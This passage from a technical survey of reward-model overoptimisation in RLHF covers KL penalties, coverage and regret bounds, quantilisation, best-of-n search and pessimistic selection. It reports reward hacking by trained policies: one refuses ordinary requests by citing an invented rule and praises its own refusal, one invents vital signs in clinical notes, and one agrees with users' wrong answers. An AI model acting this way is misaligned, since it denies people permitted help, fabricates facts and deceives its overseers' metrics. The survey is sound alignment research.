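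The last column shows results for gradient regularisation, which penalises steep slopes in the training objective. This steers the model towards settings where small changes in its parameters barely affect the score. The model may move far from the reference policy, but it still did better than with the KL penalty in all four cases. Staying close to the reference policy is therefore not the only way to limit the damage from a flawed reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong.

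They also tested the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the training preferences and judged the final answers. A 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 26.3 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, 44.2 per cent after training without a penalty and 52.8 per cent after training with one. They searched for the best penalty strength for each model size, so the gain from the penalty may be smaller when the strength is chosen in advance.

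*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that the penalty's benefit depends on the reward model. With an ordinary reward model, the penalty led to much better policies. After further training had made the reward model pessimistic, so that it no longer overrated unfamiliar responses, policies did better without the penalty.

In other experiments, the penalty didn't prevent failure. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on scores from smaller judges, which had learned to imitate a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, most of the resulting policies eventually received their highest possible score, 9, while the stronger judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they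 nor a KL penalty prevented it.

The training method is one possible explanation. It subtracts the average score for a prompt from each response's score, then divides the result by the spread of scores for that prompt. When all the responses score nearly the same, this division magnifies tiny differences, so a penalty of fixed strength restrains the policy less. The nominal strength of the penalty is then a poor guide to the temperature τ in the formulas above.

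A strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories by direct preference optimisation, which learns from a judge's pairwise verdicts. The method's penalty coefficient plays the role of τ. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, rated the results. As the coefficient fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo points, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 765-point lead wins about 99 per cent of comparisons. The sweep covered only 260 training steps, so it doesn't rule out a later decline with the weakest penalty.

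The larger judge is itself an approximate utility. It came from the same model family as the smaller judges and had labelled their training data, so they may share its errors. In one of the main runs, with a coefficient of 0.02, 94 per cent of the stories at the peak rating began with the same line.

Liu and colleagues found a more serious failure of this kind when their smaller judges did reason before scoring. The policies then scored highly with gpt-oss-120b too, but one did so by refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented rule against them, and adding a note that praised the refusal. Liu and colleagues trained these policies without a KL penalty, and anyone who relied on gpt-oss-120b's scores would have concluded that none was needed.

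## Small average error, large loss

Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 equally likely responses to a prompt and gets all but one exactly right. The correctly scored responses have utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The remaining response is harmful and has a true utility of −8, but the reward model gives it a score of 2, an error of 10. The average error is only 0.001, but a maximiser picks the harmful response because it has the highest score, and its regret is 9.

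The 2δ bound allows for this, since the uniform error δ is 10. But measuring δ requires checking every response, so developers test a reward model on a sample and report the average error. A random sample of 1,000 responses would miss the harmful one 90 per cent of the time, and the reward model would pass the test with no errors.

### From average error to regret

Let μ(x) be the probability that the test draws response x, and let m be the average of |û(x) − u(x)| under μ. Suppose a policy π gives no response more than C times the probability that μ gives it. In other words, the density ratio π(x)/μ(x) never exceeds C. The policy's own average error is then

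Σ π(x)·|û(x) − u(x)| ≤ C·Σ μ(x)·|û(x) − u(x)| = C·m.

A small C means good coverage: the test often draws the responses that the policy gives.

Now let π̂ be the policy with the highest expected score and π* the policy with the highest expected true utility, with density ratios of at most Ĉ and C*. The regret of π̂ is

E_π*[u] − E_π̂[u] = E_π*[u − û] + (E_π*[û] − E_π̂[û]) + E_π̂[û − u].

The bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises the expected score. The other two terms are at most C*·m and Ĉ·m, so the regret is at most

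(Ĉ + C*)·m.

In the example, each policy puts all its probability on one of the 10,000 responses. Both constants are therefore 10,000, and the bound is 20,000 × 0.001 = 20, the same as 2δ. We can reduce C* by comparing π̂ with a slightly worse policy than the optimal one, such as one that picks at random from the 100 truly best responses. That policy has a density ratio of 100 and loses only 0.005 in utility, so the C* share of the bound falls from 10 to about 0.1. We can't reduce Ĉ this way, because it depends on which policy the search finds.

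Many tests report the root-mean-square error instead, which is 0.1 in the example. A policy's average error is at most the root of its average squared error, which is at most √C times the root-mean-square error under μ. With C = 10,000, the bound for each policy is again 100 × 0.1 = 10. Which bound is tighter depends on how the errors are distributed. For a policy with C = 100, the single large error in the example leads to a bound of 0.1 from the average and 1 from the root mean square. If û were instead off by 0.1 on every response, the bound would be 10 from the average and 1 from the root mean square.

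These bounds also determine how much testing a guarantee needs. Suppose errors can be as large as 10 and a developer wants C·m below 0.1 for a policy with C = 100, so m must be below 0.001. If every error had the maximum size, fewer than one response in 10,000 could be wrong. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 labelled responses with no errors.

A Kullback–Leibler penalty doesn't cap C, because it limits the average logarithm of the density ratio, not the ratio's maximum. For example, a policy could give the harmful response 10 per cent of the time and otherwise sample evenly from the other responses. Its divergence from the reference policy would be only 0.6, but its average error would be 1, a thousand times the average error in the test.

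### A bound for penalised training

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a coverage bound for the RLHF objective itself. Let J(π) be the expected true utility minus the penalty, E_π[u] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The softened policy for u, written π_u, maximises J, while training on û produces the softened policy π̂. If μ can draw every response that the reference policy can give, then

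J(π_u) − J(π̂) ≤ C·Var_μ(û − u) / (2τ).

For each t between 0 and 1, let π_t be the softened policy for the blend (1 − t)û + tu, so that π_0 = π̂ and π_1 = π_u. Here C is the largest density ratio of any π_t relative to μ.

The proof has three steps.

- By the identity behind the softened policy, with u in place of û, the left-hand side equals τ·KL(π̂ ‖ π_u).
- Let A(t) be the logarithm of the normalising sum for π_t. Its first derivative is the average of (u − û)/τ under π_t, and its second derivative is the variance of (u − û)/τ. Writing out the divergence gives A(1) − A(0) − A′(0), which by Taylor's theorem is the integral of (1 − t)·A″(t) from 0 to 1.
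- The variance of u − û under π_t is at most its average squared distance from any fixed number. Taking the mean of u − û under μ as that number, and changing the distribution from π_t to μ, gives at most C·Var_μ(û − u). The integral of 1 − t is one half.

The theorem's bound depends on the squared error, so it is strong when errors are small and weak when they are large but rare. With an average error of zero, a standard deviation of 0.01, C = 10 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.005, while the root-mean-square bound for two policies is 0.063. With 10,000 responses and τ = 0.1, the softened policy gives the harmful response 96 per cent of the time. The loss in J is then about 9.3, while the theorem's bound is about 480. The theorem also compares π̂ only with π_u, so it leaves out any utility lost through the softening itself.

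### Choosing which responses to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues use the theorem to decide which responses experts should label when labels are limited. A developer has a cheap judge, often a language model, that assigns scores û₀, and can obtain true utilities for only n responses. The developer uses these labels to correct the judge's scores, which gives û, and then trains a policy on û. Developers commonly label samples from the reference policy. In the 10,000-response example, finding the error this way would take 10,000 labels on average, while the softened policy for û₀, denoted π₀, would probably produce the harmful response on the first draw.

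The coverage constant depends on u, which the developer doesn't know. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that u and the corrected û each differ from û₀ by a function with variance at most M² under π₀ and spread at most S. For each response, they take the highest probability that the softened policy for any utility function within these bounds gives it, and they call these values the envelope. Scaling the envelope to sum to 1 gives the sampling distribution with the smallest worst-case coverage constant, a result that goes back to Shtarkov's work on data compression.

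For any μ, the worst-case constant is the largest value of envelope(x)/μ(x). This maximum is at least the ratio's average under μ, which is the sum of the envelope over all responses. If μ is proportional to the envelope, the ratio is the same everywhere, so the constant equals that sum, its smallest possible value.

If p is the probability of a response under π₀, its envelope value is

p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(−σ/τ)),

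where σ is the smaller of S and M/√(p(1 − p)). Relative to π₀, the envelope shifts probability towards rarer responses. With σ/τ = 3, it multiplies a probability of 0.5 by 1.9 and one of 0.001 by 20 before scaling. To sample from it, a developer can draw responses from π₀ and accept each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. This can be hopelessly slow: in two simulated settings, one accepted response would have required an expected 240,000 and 13 million draws. The alternative is to train a policy on û₀ plus a bonus for rare responses, which worked in small simulations but which nobody has yet scaled to language models.

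### What the labels found

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. An 8-billion-parameter judge model scored the notes for completeness and gave credit for recorded vital signs, including invented ones. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18.

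GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the physicians whose opinion would be the true utility. For each source of samples, it labelled eight notes, and a second model rewrote the judge's scoring rules in response. Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the revised scores with three random seeds. After 64 updates the results were:

| Source of the eight notes | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
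|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.589 | 29 of 192 | 6.72 |
| π₀ | 0.680 | 1 of 192 | 3.56 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 of 192 | 4.62 |

Before training, quality was 0.651 and 1.6 per cent of notes had three or more invented vital signs. After 128 updates, that share was 19.8 per cent with labels from the reference policy and 1.0 per cent with labels from the envelope. Quality was 0.563 and 0.658 respectively, a difference of 0.095 (95 per cent interval 0.049 to 0.150). The original judge's completeness score rose in both cases, so it did not reveal the problem with the reference-policy labels.

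The source of the labels clearly mattered, but the envelope did no better than plain samples from π₀. The two sources shared 17 of their 24 notes, and the π₀ version made significantly fewer unsupported claims. The formula suggests why. The judge's scores and the reference scores both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between any two such functions has a spread of at most 2. With S = 2 and the experiment's τ of 0.1, the multiplier is almost constant for any response with a probability well below e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. Notes of several hundred tokens are usually far less likely than that, so the envelope would be nearly identical to π₀. To make the two differ, Dandapanthula and colleagues adjusted S between 2 and 256 until the sampler accepted about 80 per cent of draws. Most of that range exceeds the largest possible spread.

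A second experiment restricted the output to two answers, so every quantity could be computed exactly. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 58 trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time at first and 37.7 per cent after optimisation against the judge at τ = 0.25. Correcting the judge with 256 labels from the reference policy reduced the error rate only to 33.5 per cent, while labels from π₀ reduced it to 4.8 per cent and labels from the envelope to 2.1 per cent. Labelling all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, 1,055 from π₀ and more than 14,000 from the reference policy.

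The envelope had a much larger advantage in a simulation with four bad outputs that the judge overrated by different amounts. π₀ concentrated on the most overrated one, so its labels corrected that error and rarely reached the other three. Without any correction, the loss in J was about 4. With 64 labels, it stayed above 3.4 using π₀ and fell below 0.2 using the envelope. Repeated rounds of labelling and training would presumably expose the four outputs one at a time, since correcting the worst makes the next one the most attractive. But each round would need a new training run, which the envelope is meant to avoid.

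### Comparisons drawn from elsewhere

Coverage can also be poor earlier, when developers fit the reward model to comparisons between responses that the policy will seldom give. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this for a population of users who disagree. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to a Bradley–Terry model with noise level s. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility the method attains, where both policies must stay within the same divergence from the reference policy.

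Their proof that RLHF can have a huge distortion uses three responses, as in this version with s = 0.1:

| Response | Utility for 99.9% of users | Utility for 0.1% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0999 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |

Almost everyone prefers c to a and b. It loses to b in 0.105 per cent of comparisons, mostly because of the small minority, and to a in 0.062 per cent. In direct comparisons, a beats b 73 per cent of the time. But if c appears in the data 2,000 times as often as a or b, nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from their comparisons with c. Because b does slightly better in those, the fitted Bradley–Terry model scores b about 0.18 above a.

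This mistake does no harm if the policy can choose c freely. But suppose the reference policy gives a and b almost half the time each and practically never gives c. A limit on the divergence can keep the probability of c near zero while still letting the policy move its probability from a to b. RLHF then produces a policy that chooses b, and the average utility is a hundredth of what a would have given. More comparisons from the same source wouldn't help, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three win rates. As the noise level falls, the distortion in examples of this kind grows exponentially in 1/s.

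The loss in the same example looks smaller when measured as regret, since choosing b instead of a loses less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, the majority's utility for a equals s, so the regret shrinks as the distortion becomes very large. A ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If every utility were higher by 1, choosing b would give a ratio of about 1.1.

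Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids the problem by using win rates directly. It searches for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy within the same divergence limit. In the example, it would choose a. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is never much more than 1/(2s) when s is small, or about 5 for s = 0.1, regardless of the distribution the comparisons come from. No method can guarantee lower distortion if each user supplies only one comparison and there are many possible responses.

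They left open how RLHF performs when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. In the follow-up *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distribution of the comparison data and the reference policy. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and, for a representative range of penalty strengths, find a distortion of order B/s up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the density ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions match, the distortion is of order 1/s, which is the best possible up to a constant.

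Moderate mismatches are tolerable because the bound grows with the logarithm of the density ratio. A ratio of 1,000 gives a B of 6.9 and a ratio of a million gives 13.8, so squaring the ratio only doubles the bound. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The earlier bounds, with their factor of C, are far less favourable, but they allow any pattern of errors, whereas here the errors come only from fitting one Bradley–Terry model to users who disagree, with unlimited data and a separate score for every response. A reward model that must generalise from limited data can make other mistakes.

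### Capping the density ratio

A developer can fix C in advance instead of estimating it after training. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, a rule that does this, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, describes the rule as choosing at random from the top few per cent of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution could weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

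A quantiliser with top fraction q and base distribution μ multiplies the probability of every option in the top fraction by 1/q and gives all others zero. If an option straddles the cut-off, the quantiliser counts only the part of its probability that fits within the top fraction. The density ratio is therefore at most 1/q. If options carry some hidden harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of sampling from μ. Using the top 10 per cent gives at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and using the top 1 per cent gives at most 100 times.

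No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If we know only the cost's average under μ, all of the cost could fall on the option with the largest density ratio, so a rule must keep every ratio at or below 1/q to keep the guarantee. A quantiliser maximises the expected score under that limit by giving the top option as much probability as allowed, then the next, until the probability runs out. The same reasoning turns the coverage bound into a regret bound, under which a quantiliser loses at most 2m/q compared with the best policy that obeys the same limit.

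For the 10,000 responses, the choice of q has these effects:

| Top fraction q | Responses it draws from | Chance of the harmful one | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 400 | 0.25% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% | 9 |

At q = 0.01, the divergence from the base distribution is log 100, or 4.6. This is almost eight times the divergence of the earlier policy with a 10 per cent chance of the harmful response, but the expected error is only a tenth as large. Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n draws, also caps the density ratio at n.

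The best q in the table depends on how often the reward model errs and by how much, which the developer wouldn't know. A quantiliser also seldom finds options that are very rare in the base distribution. If only one response in a million solves a problem, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts, even if û scores it perfectly. The guarantee limits risk only relative to the base distribution, so a disaster that happens once in a million draws from that distribution could happen once in 10,000 draws from the quantiliser.

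The base distribution therefore has to be safe as it stands. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the distribution comes from a human teacher. Teachers may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but they are unlikely to forget mistakes they often make themselves, so costs missing from û should be rare under the teacher's own behaviour. MIRI lists dependence on the base distribution as a weakness of the method, and adds that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

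Quantilisers also work poorly in repeated games, because density ratios multiply across steps. Suppose some harm requires ten particular actions in a row, each with a base probability of 0.1. Under the base distribution, this happens once in ten billion attempts. If û ranks the harmful action highest at every step, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 takes it every time, so the harm is certain. Ranking whole plans and drawing once from the top tenth would limit the probability of harm to at most ten times its base value, or one in a billion. If the cost of each step doesn't depend on the actions taken at other steps, the expected total cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises this case to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy.

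## Stronger search against a fixed reward model

A reward model that is harmless under a weak search can be harmful under a stronger one. Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to vary search strength while keeping û fixed. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with û and returns the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 this is the reference policy, and as n grows the result approaches exact maximisation of û.

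### What n draws can do

Best-of-n can return only a response it has drawn, and the probability of drawing a response y at least once in n attempts is at most n·π_ref(y). So best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under π_ref, and the coverage bound applies with a density ratio of n.

Let σ be the root-mean-square error of û under π_ref. The average error of the selected response is at most √n·σ, whether it is selected with û or u. For the same draws, the response selected with û scores at least as high under û as the one selected with u, so selecting with û instead of u lowers the average u of the selected response by at most 2√n·σ.

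In the earlier example with one overrated harmful response among 10,000, σ is 0.1. The regret relative to the best response is 0.50 for a single draw and 0.10 for n = 10. It is lowest, at about 0.06, near n = 33, then climbs to 0.10 at n = 100, 0.86 at n = 1,000 and 5.7 at n = 10,000. Regret falls at first because more draws find better responses, then rises because they are also more likely to include the harmful one.

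Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-n with any policy π*, including one that n draws could not imitate. Let A* be the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over the responses that π* gives, and let true utilities lie between 0 and R. Once n is somewhat larger than A*, the regret is at most a constant times

R·A*·log(R/σ)/n + √n·σ.

The first term accounts for the risk that none of the draws is as good as a response from π*. The second is the loss from selecting with û. The best n balances the two and gives a regret of order σ^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n does better in the worst case. For σ = 0.001, σ^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times σ. If π* also has a bounded maximum density ratio C*, about C*·log(R/σ) draws are enough, and the regret is of order √C*·σ, up to a logarithmic factor.

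They also show that the √n growth can occur, but the proof uses a different reward model for each n. One such model is exact except on one response, which has probability 1/n and an error of √n·σ. The model's root-mean-square error is σ, and best-of-n draws the flawed response 63 per cent of the time when n is large. For any single reward model with bounded errors, the regret eventually stops growing.

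### Normal errors

With well-behaved errors, the loss is far below the bound. Suppose that û = u + e, where the utility u and the error e are independent and each has a standard normal distribution among the reference policy's responses. The score û then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so for n = 1,000 the selected response has an expected score of 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Because u and e have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that score on average. The expected true utility is therefore about 2.3, compared with 3.2 for selection with u.

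The loss is 0.95, while the bound 2√n·σ is 63. The response's score is twice its true utility, but selection has still raised true utility from 0 to 2.3. A million draws would raise it to about 3.4.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when the variances are unequal, the share of the selected score that is true utility is Var(u)/(Var(u) + Var(e)). If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the share would be a tenth, and 1,000 draws would yield a score of about 10 and a true utility of about 1. True utility keeps rising with n in this model however noisy û is, so independent normal noise can't explain cases in which a stronger search makes responses worse.

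### How the tail of the error decides the limit

The result changes if very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose u is still standard normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger t with probability t⁻³. A score of 10 now occurs about once in 1,000 draws. Because a true utility near 10 is practically impossible, almost all of that score must be error, and the response's expected true utility is only 0.42. A score of 100 occurs about once in a million draws, and the expected true utility falls to 0.04, barely better than the 0 expected from a single random draw.

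*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves general versions of both results. It models search as picking a response at random from those that score at least t, and lets t grow. Error and utility are independent in both theorems.

- With heavy-tailed errors, expected true utility returns to its mean under the reference policy. "Heavy-tailed" here means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. The tail of u must also be sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error.
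- With light-tailed errors, expected true utility grows without limit, provided that u itself has no upper bound. The errors are light enough if, for large t, an error above t + 1 is vanishingly rare compared with one above t. Normal errors qualify but exponential ones don't.

It matters whether the error is independent of the true utility u. In a counterexample from the paper, u is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when u is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. High scores then come almost entirely from responses with utilities between −1 and 1. The paper gives the limit of expected true utility as 0, but it should be 1, because within that range a higher utility makes a high score much more likely. With either limit, expected true utility stops growing even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility.

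Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso sampled scores from two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked approximately normal when a chat model wrote the responses, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13.35, roughly that of best-of-n with 1.7 million draws. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

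*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more favourable result for best-of-n. If the chance of a reward above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, the expected reward of best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). By contrast, when the tail is heavy, a policy that barely diverges from the reference policy can have an arbitrarily high expected reward. The two papers are compatible because a limit on how fast the reward grows doesn't ensure that any of the growth is true utility.

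### A rise and fall without heavy tails

True utility can rise and then collapse even when all the distributions are normal. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) consider questions where the scores of right and wrong answers follow separate normal distributions. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy rises at first and then tends to zero as n grows.

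Suppose half the answers are right, right answers score 2 points higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. A right answer outscores a wrong one 87 per cent of the time, so moving from one draw to two raises accuracy from 50 to 68 per cent. Yano and colleagues estimate the n at which the top wrong score catches up as

exp(gap² / (2 × difference in spread²)),

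where the gap is between the two means. This is about 3,000 here, and only 7 if the gap is 1 point. They call it a leading-order scale rather than an exact optimum, and it can be far off. In this example the medians of the two top scores meet at about 44,000 draws, because the approximation overstates how high the best of n normal draws reaches.

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it prefers the better of two responses. That test measures exactly how well the model selects from n = 2 responses, but it may not capture the model's accuracy among the highest-scoring responses, which determines the result at n = 10,000.

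Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that works without knowing the correct answers. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops near the estimated crossing point. This would mislead if a common type of wrong answer scored higher on average than the right ones. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also estimates the shape of the upper tail for each prompt and uses it to decide how far to trust high scores.

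### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the rise and fall systematically. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the required numbers, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for u. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the outputs of GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion parameters, or 6 billion in some runs, against the smaller reward models, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

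With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-n without ties, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. In the normal example, true utility is close to 0.95d at both 1,000 and a million draws, so β would be almost zero. If β is clearly positive, the errors aren't just independent normal noise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the decline to dependence between error and utility, because the open reward models it tested appeared light-tailed.

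Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The larger policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the divergence at which one method becomes harmful is a poor guide to when the other does.

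In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on training settings. Ackermann and colleagues later found that the penalty improved results. The findings need not conflict, because early stopping also helps when training would otherwise continue past the peak gold score.

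### What later work changed

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the curve had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the true utilities are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, the policy may diverge from the reference policy by at most K, and the training data contain M comparisons. The gain in true utility is then at most

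s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality, which bounds the gain by K/t + ts²/2 for every t > 0. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s·√(2K). For K = 5.9 and s = 1 this is 3.4, slightly more than the 3.2 that best-of-1,000 achieves with the true utility. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. Aouad and colleagues construct comparisons and a reward model that come within a constant factor of the bound.

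Because the square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, doubling the gain once data are the limiting factor requires raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The formula also implies that the divergence budget should grow with log(pM). The formula describes the best attainable gain, so it levels off where the 2022 curves fall.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance and held for both best-of-n and direct reweighting of the policy.

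### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues prove that no method with access only to û and samples from π_ref can guarantee a regret below √A*·σ/4 in the worst case. Best-of-n falls short of this because n has two jobs: a large n finds good responses and a small n limits exploitation. Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates them. It aims for the policy

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, û(y) − λ)/τ,

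where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy maximises E[û] minus τ times the χ²-divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref. The penalty is well suited to the problem because a policy's average error is at most σ times the square root of its average density ratio, and the χ²-divergence rises in step with that ratio.

Under the pessimistic policy, a response's density ratio grows in proportion to the amount by which its score exceeds λ, while under the softened policy it grows exponentially with the score. In the 10,000-response example with τ = 0.1, the softened policy gives the harmful response 96 per cent of the time, compared with 0.14 per cent for the pessimistic policy.

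To sample from this distribution, the system draws n responses to estimate λ, then considers responses one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to max(0, û − λ). With τ = σ/√A* and enough draws, the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant, and more draws can't push it above that guarantee. Pessimism can still do worse than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. In the same example, its regret is about 0.12 with the best τ, twice that of best-of-33. But a developer who doesn't know the error can't find the right n or the right τ.

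Huang and colleagues compared pessimism with best-of-n on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH), and the maths and chemistry parts of a knowledge test (MMLU). The language model Phi-3-Mini wrote the answers, and four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters scored them. With n = 8,192 and the best τ for each setting, pessimism had the higher average accuracy in 8 of 12 combinations, but many differences were within the noise. Best-of-n did better in all three combinations that used the Llama reward model. Huang and colleagues suspect that the two methods often performed so similarly because answers in these tests are either right or wrong. The ideal policy then spreads its probability over the correct answers in proportion to π_ref, so its average and maximum density ratios are equal, and best-of-n is already close to optimal.

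### Adding noise to the scores

In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) add random noise to each score before picking the highest, both to limit exploitation of the reward model and to protect the privacy of the people whose judgements trained it. With Gumbel noise of scale τ, the system picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(û/τ), so the result approaches the softened policy at temperature τ as n grows.

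The privacy guarantee is another form of the stability bound for that policy. If removing or changing one person's data changes each score by at most Δ, it changes each response's probability by at most a factor of exp(2Δ/τ). A privacy budget B permits a factor of at most e^B, so the noise scale τ must be at least 2Δ/B.

With normally distributed errors and enough draws, they bound the regret by a constant times

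τ·A* + σ²/τ + σ·√A*.

The best noise scale is τ = σ/√A*, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. They conclude that privacy causes no additional loss for any privacy budget above 2Δ·√A*/σ. In their example, σ = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and A* = 2, so this threshold is about 0.8. The conclusion is correct only if the developer adds more noise than privacy requires. With a budget of B = 8 and the minimum noise, τ is 0.025 and the second term alone is 4.9, while at the best scale all three terms add up to 1.5.

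The number of draws must be at least of order exp((R + σ)/τ). At the best scale in the example, that is about 230 draws if true utilities range from 0 to 1, and over 2 billion if they range from 0 to 5. Jain and colleagues also state that the expected error of plain best-of-n grows as σ/log n, but that expression shrinks as n rises. For independent normal errors, the expected error grows on the order of √(log n).

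Much here depends on the assumption of normal errors. Huang and colleagues point out that the softened policy can miss the optimal guarantee at every temperature when only the mean squared error is known. Jain and colleagues call privacy free above a certain budget, but that budget depends on A*, which developers don't know, so they also built a private version of pessimistic selection, whose regret bound doesn't assume normal errors.

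They tested the methods on the same three tasks with Phi-3-Mini and n = 4,096. For two of the reward models, the table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw in both studies.

| Task and reward model | Huang: best-of-n | Huang: pessimism | Jain: best-of-n | Jain: with noise | Jain: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 12.1 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
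| MMLU, OASST | −5.6 | −0.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| MMLU, Llama | 25.4 | 24.5 | −12.7 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| MATH, OASST | 3.3 | 3.4 | −5.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| MATH, Llama | 41.7 | 41.5 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 10.7 |

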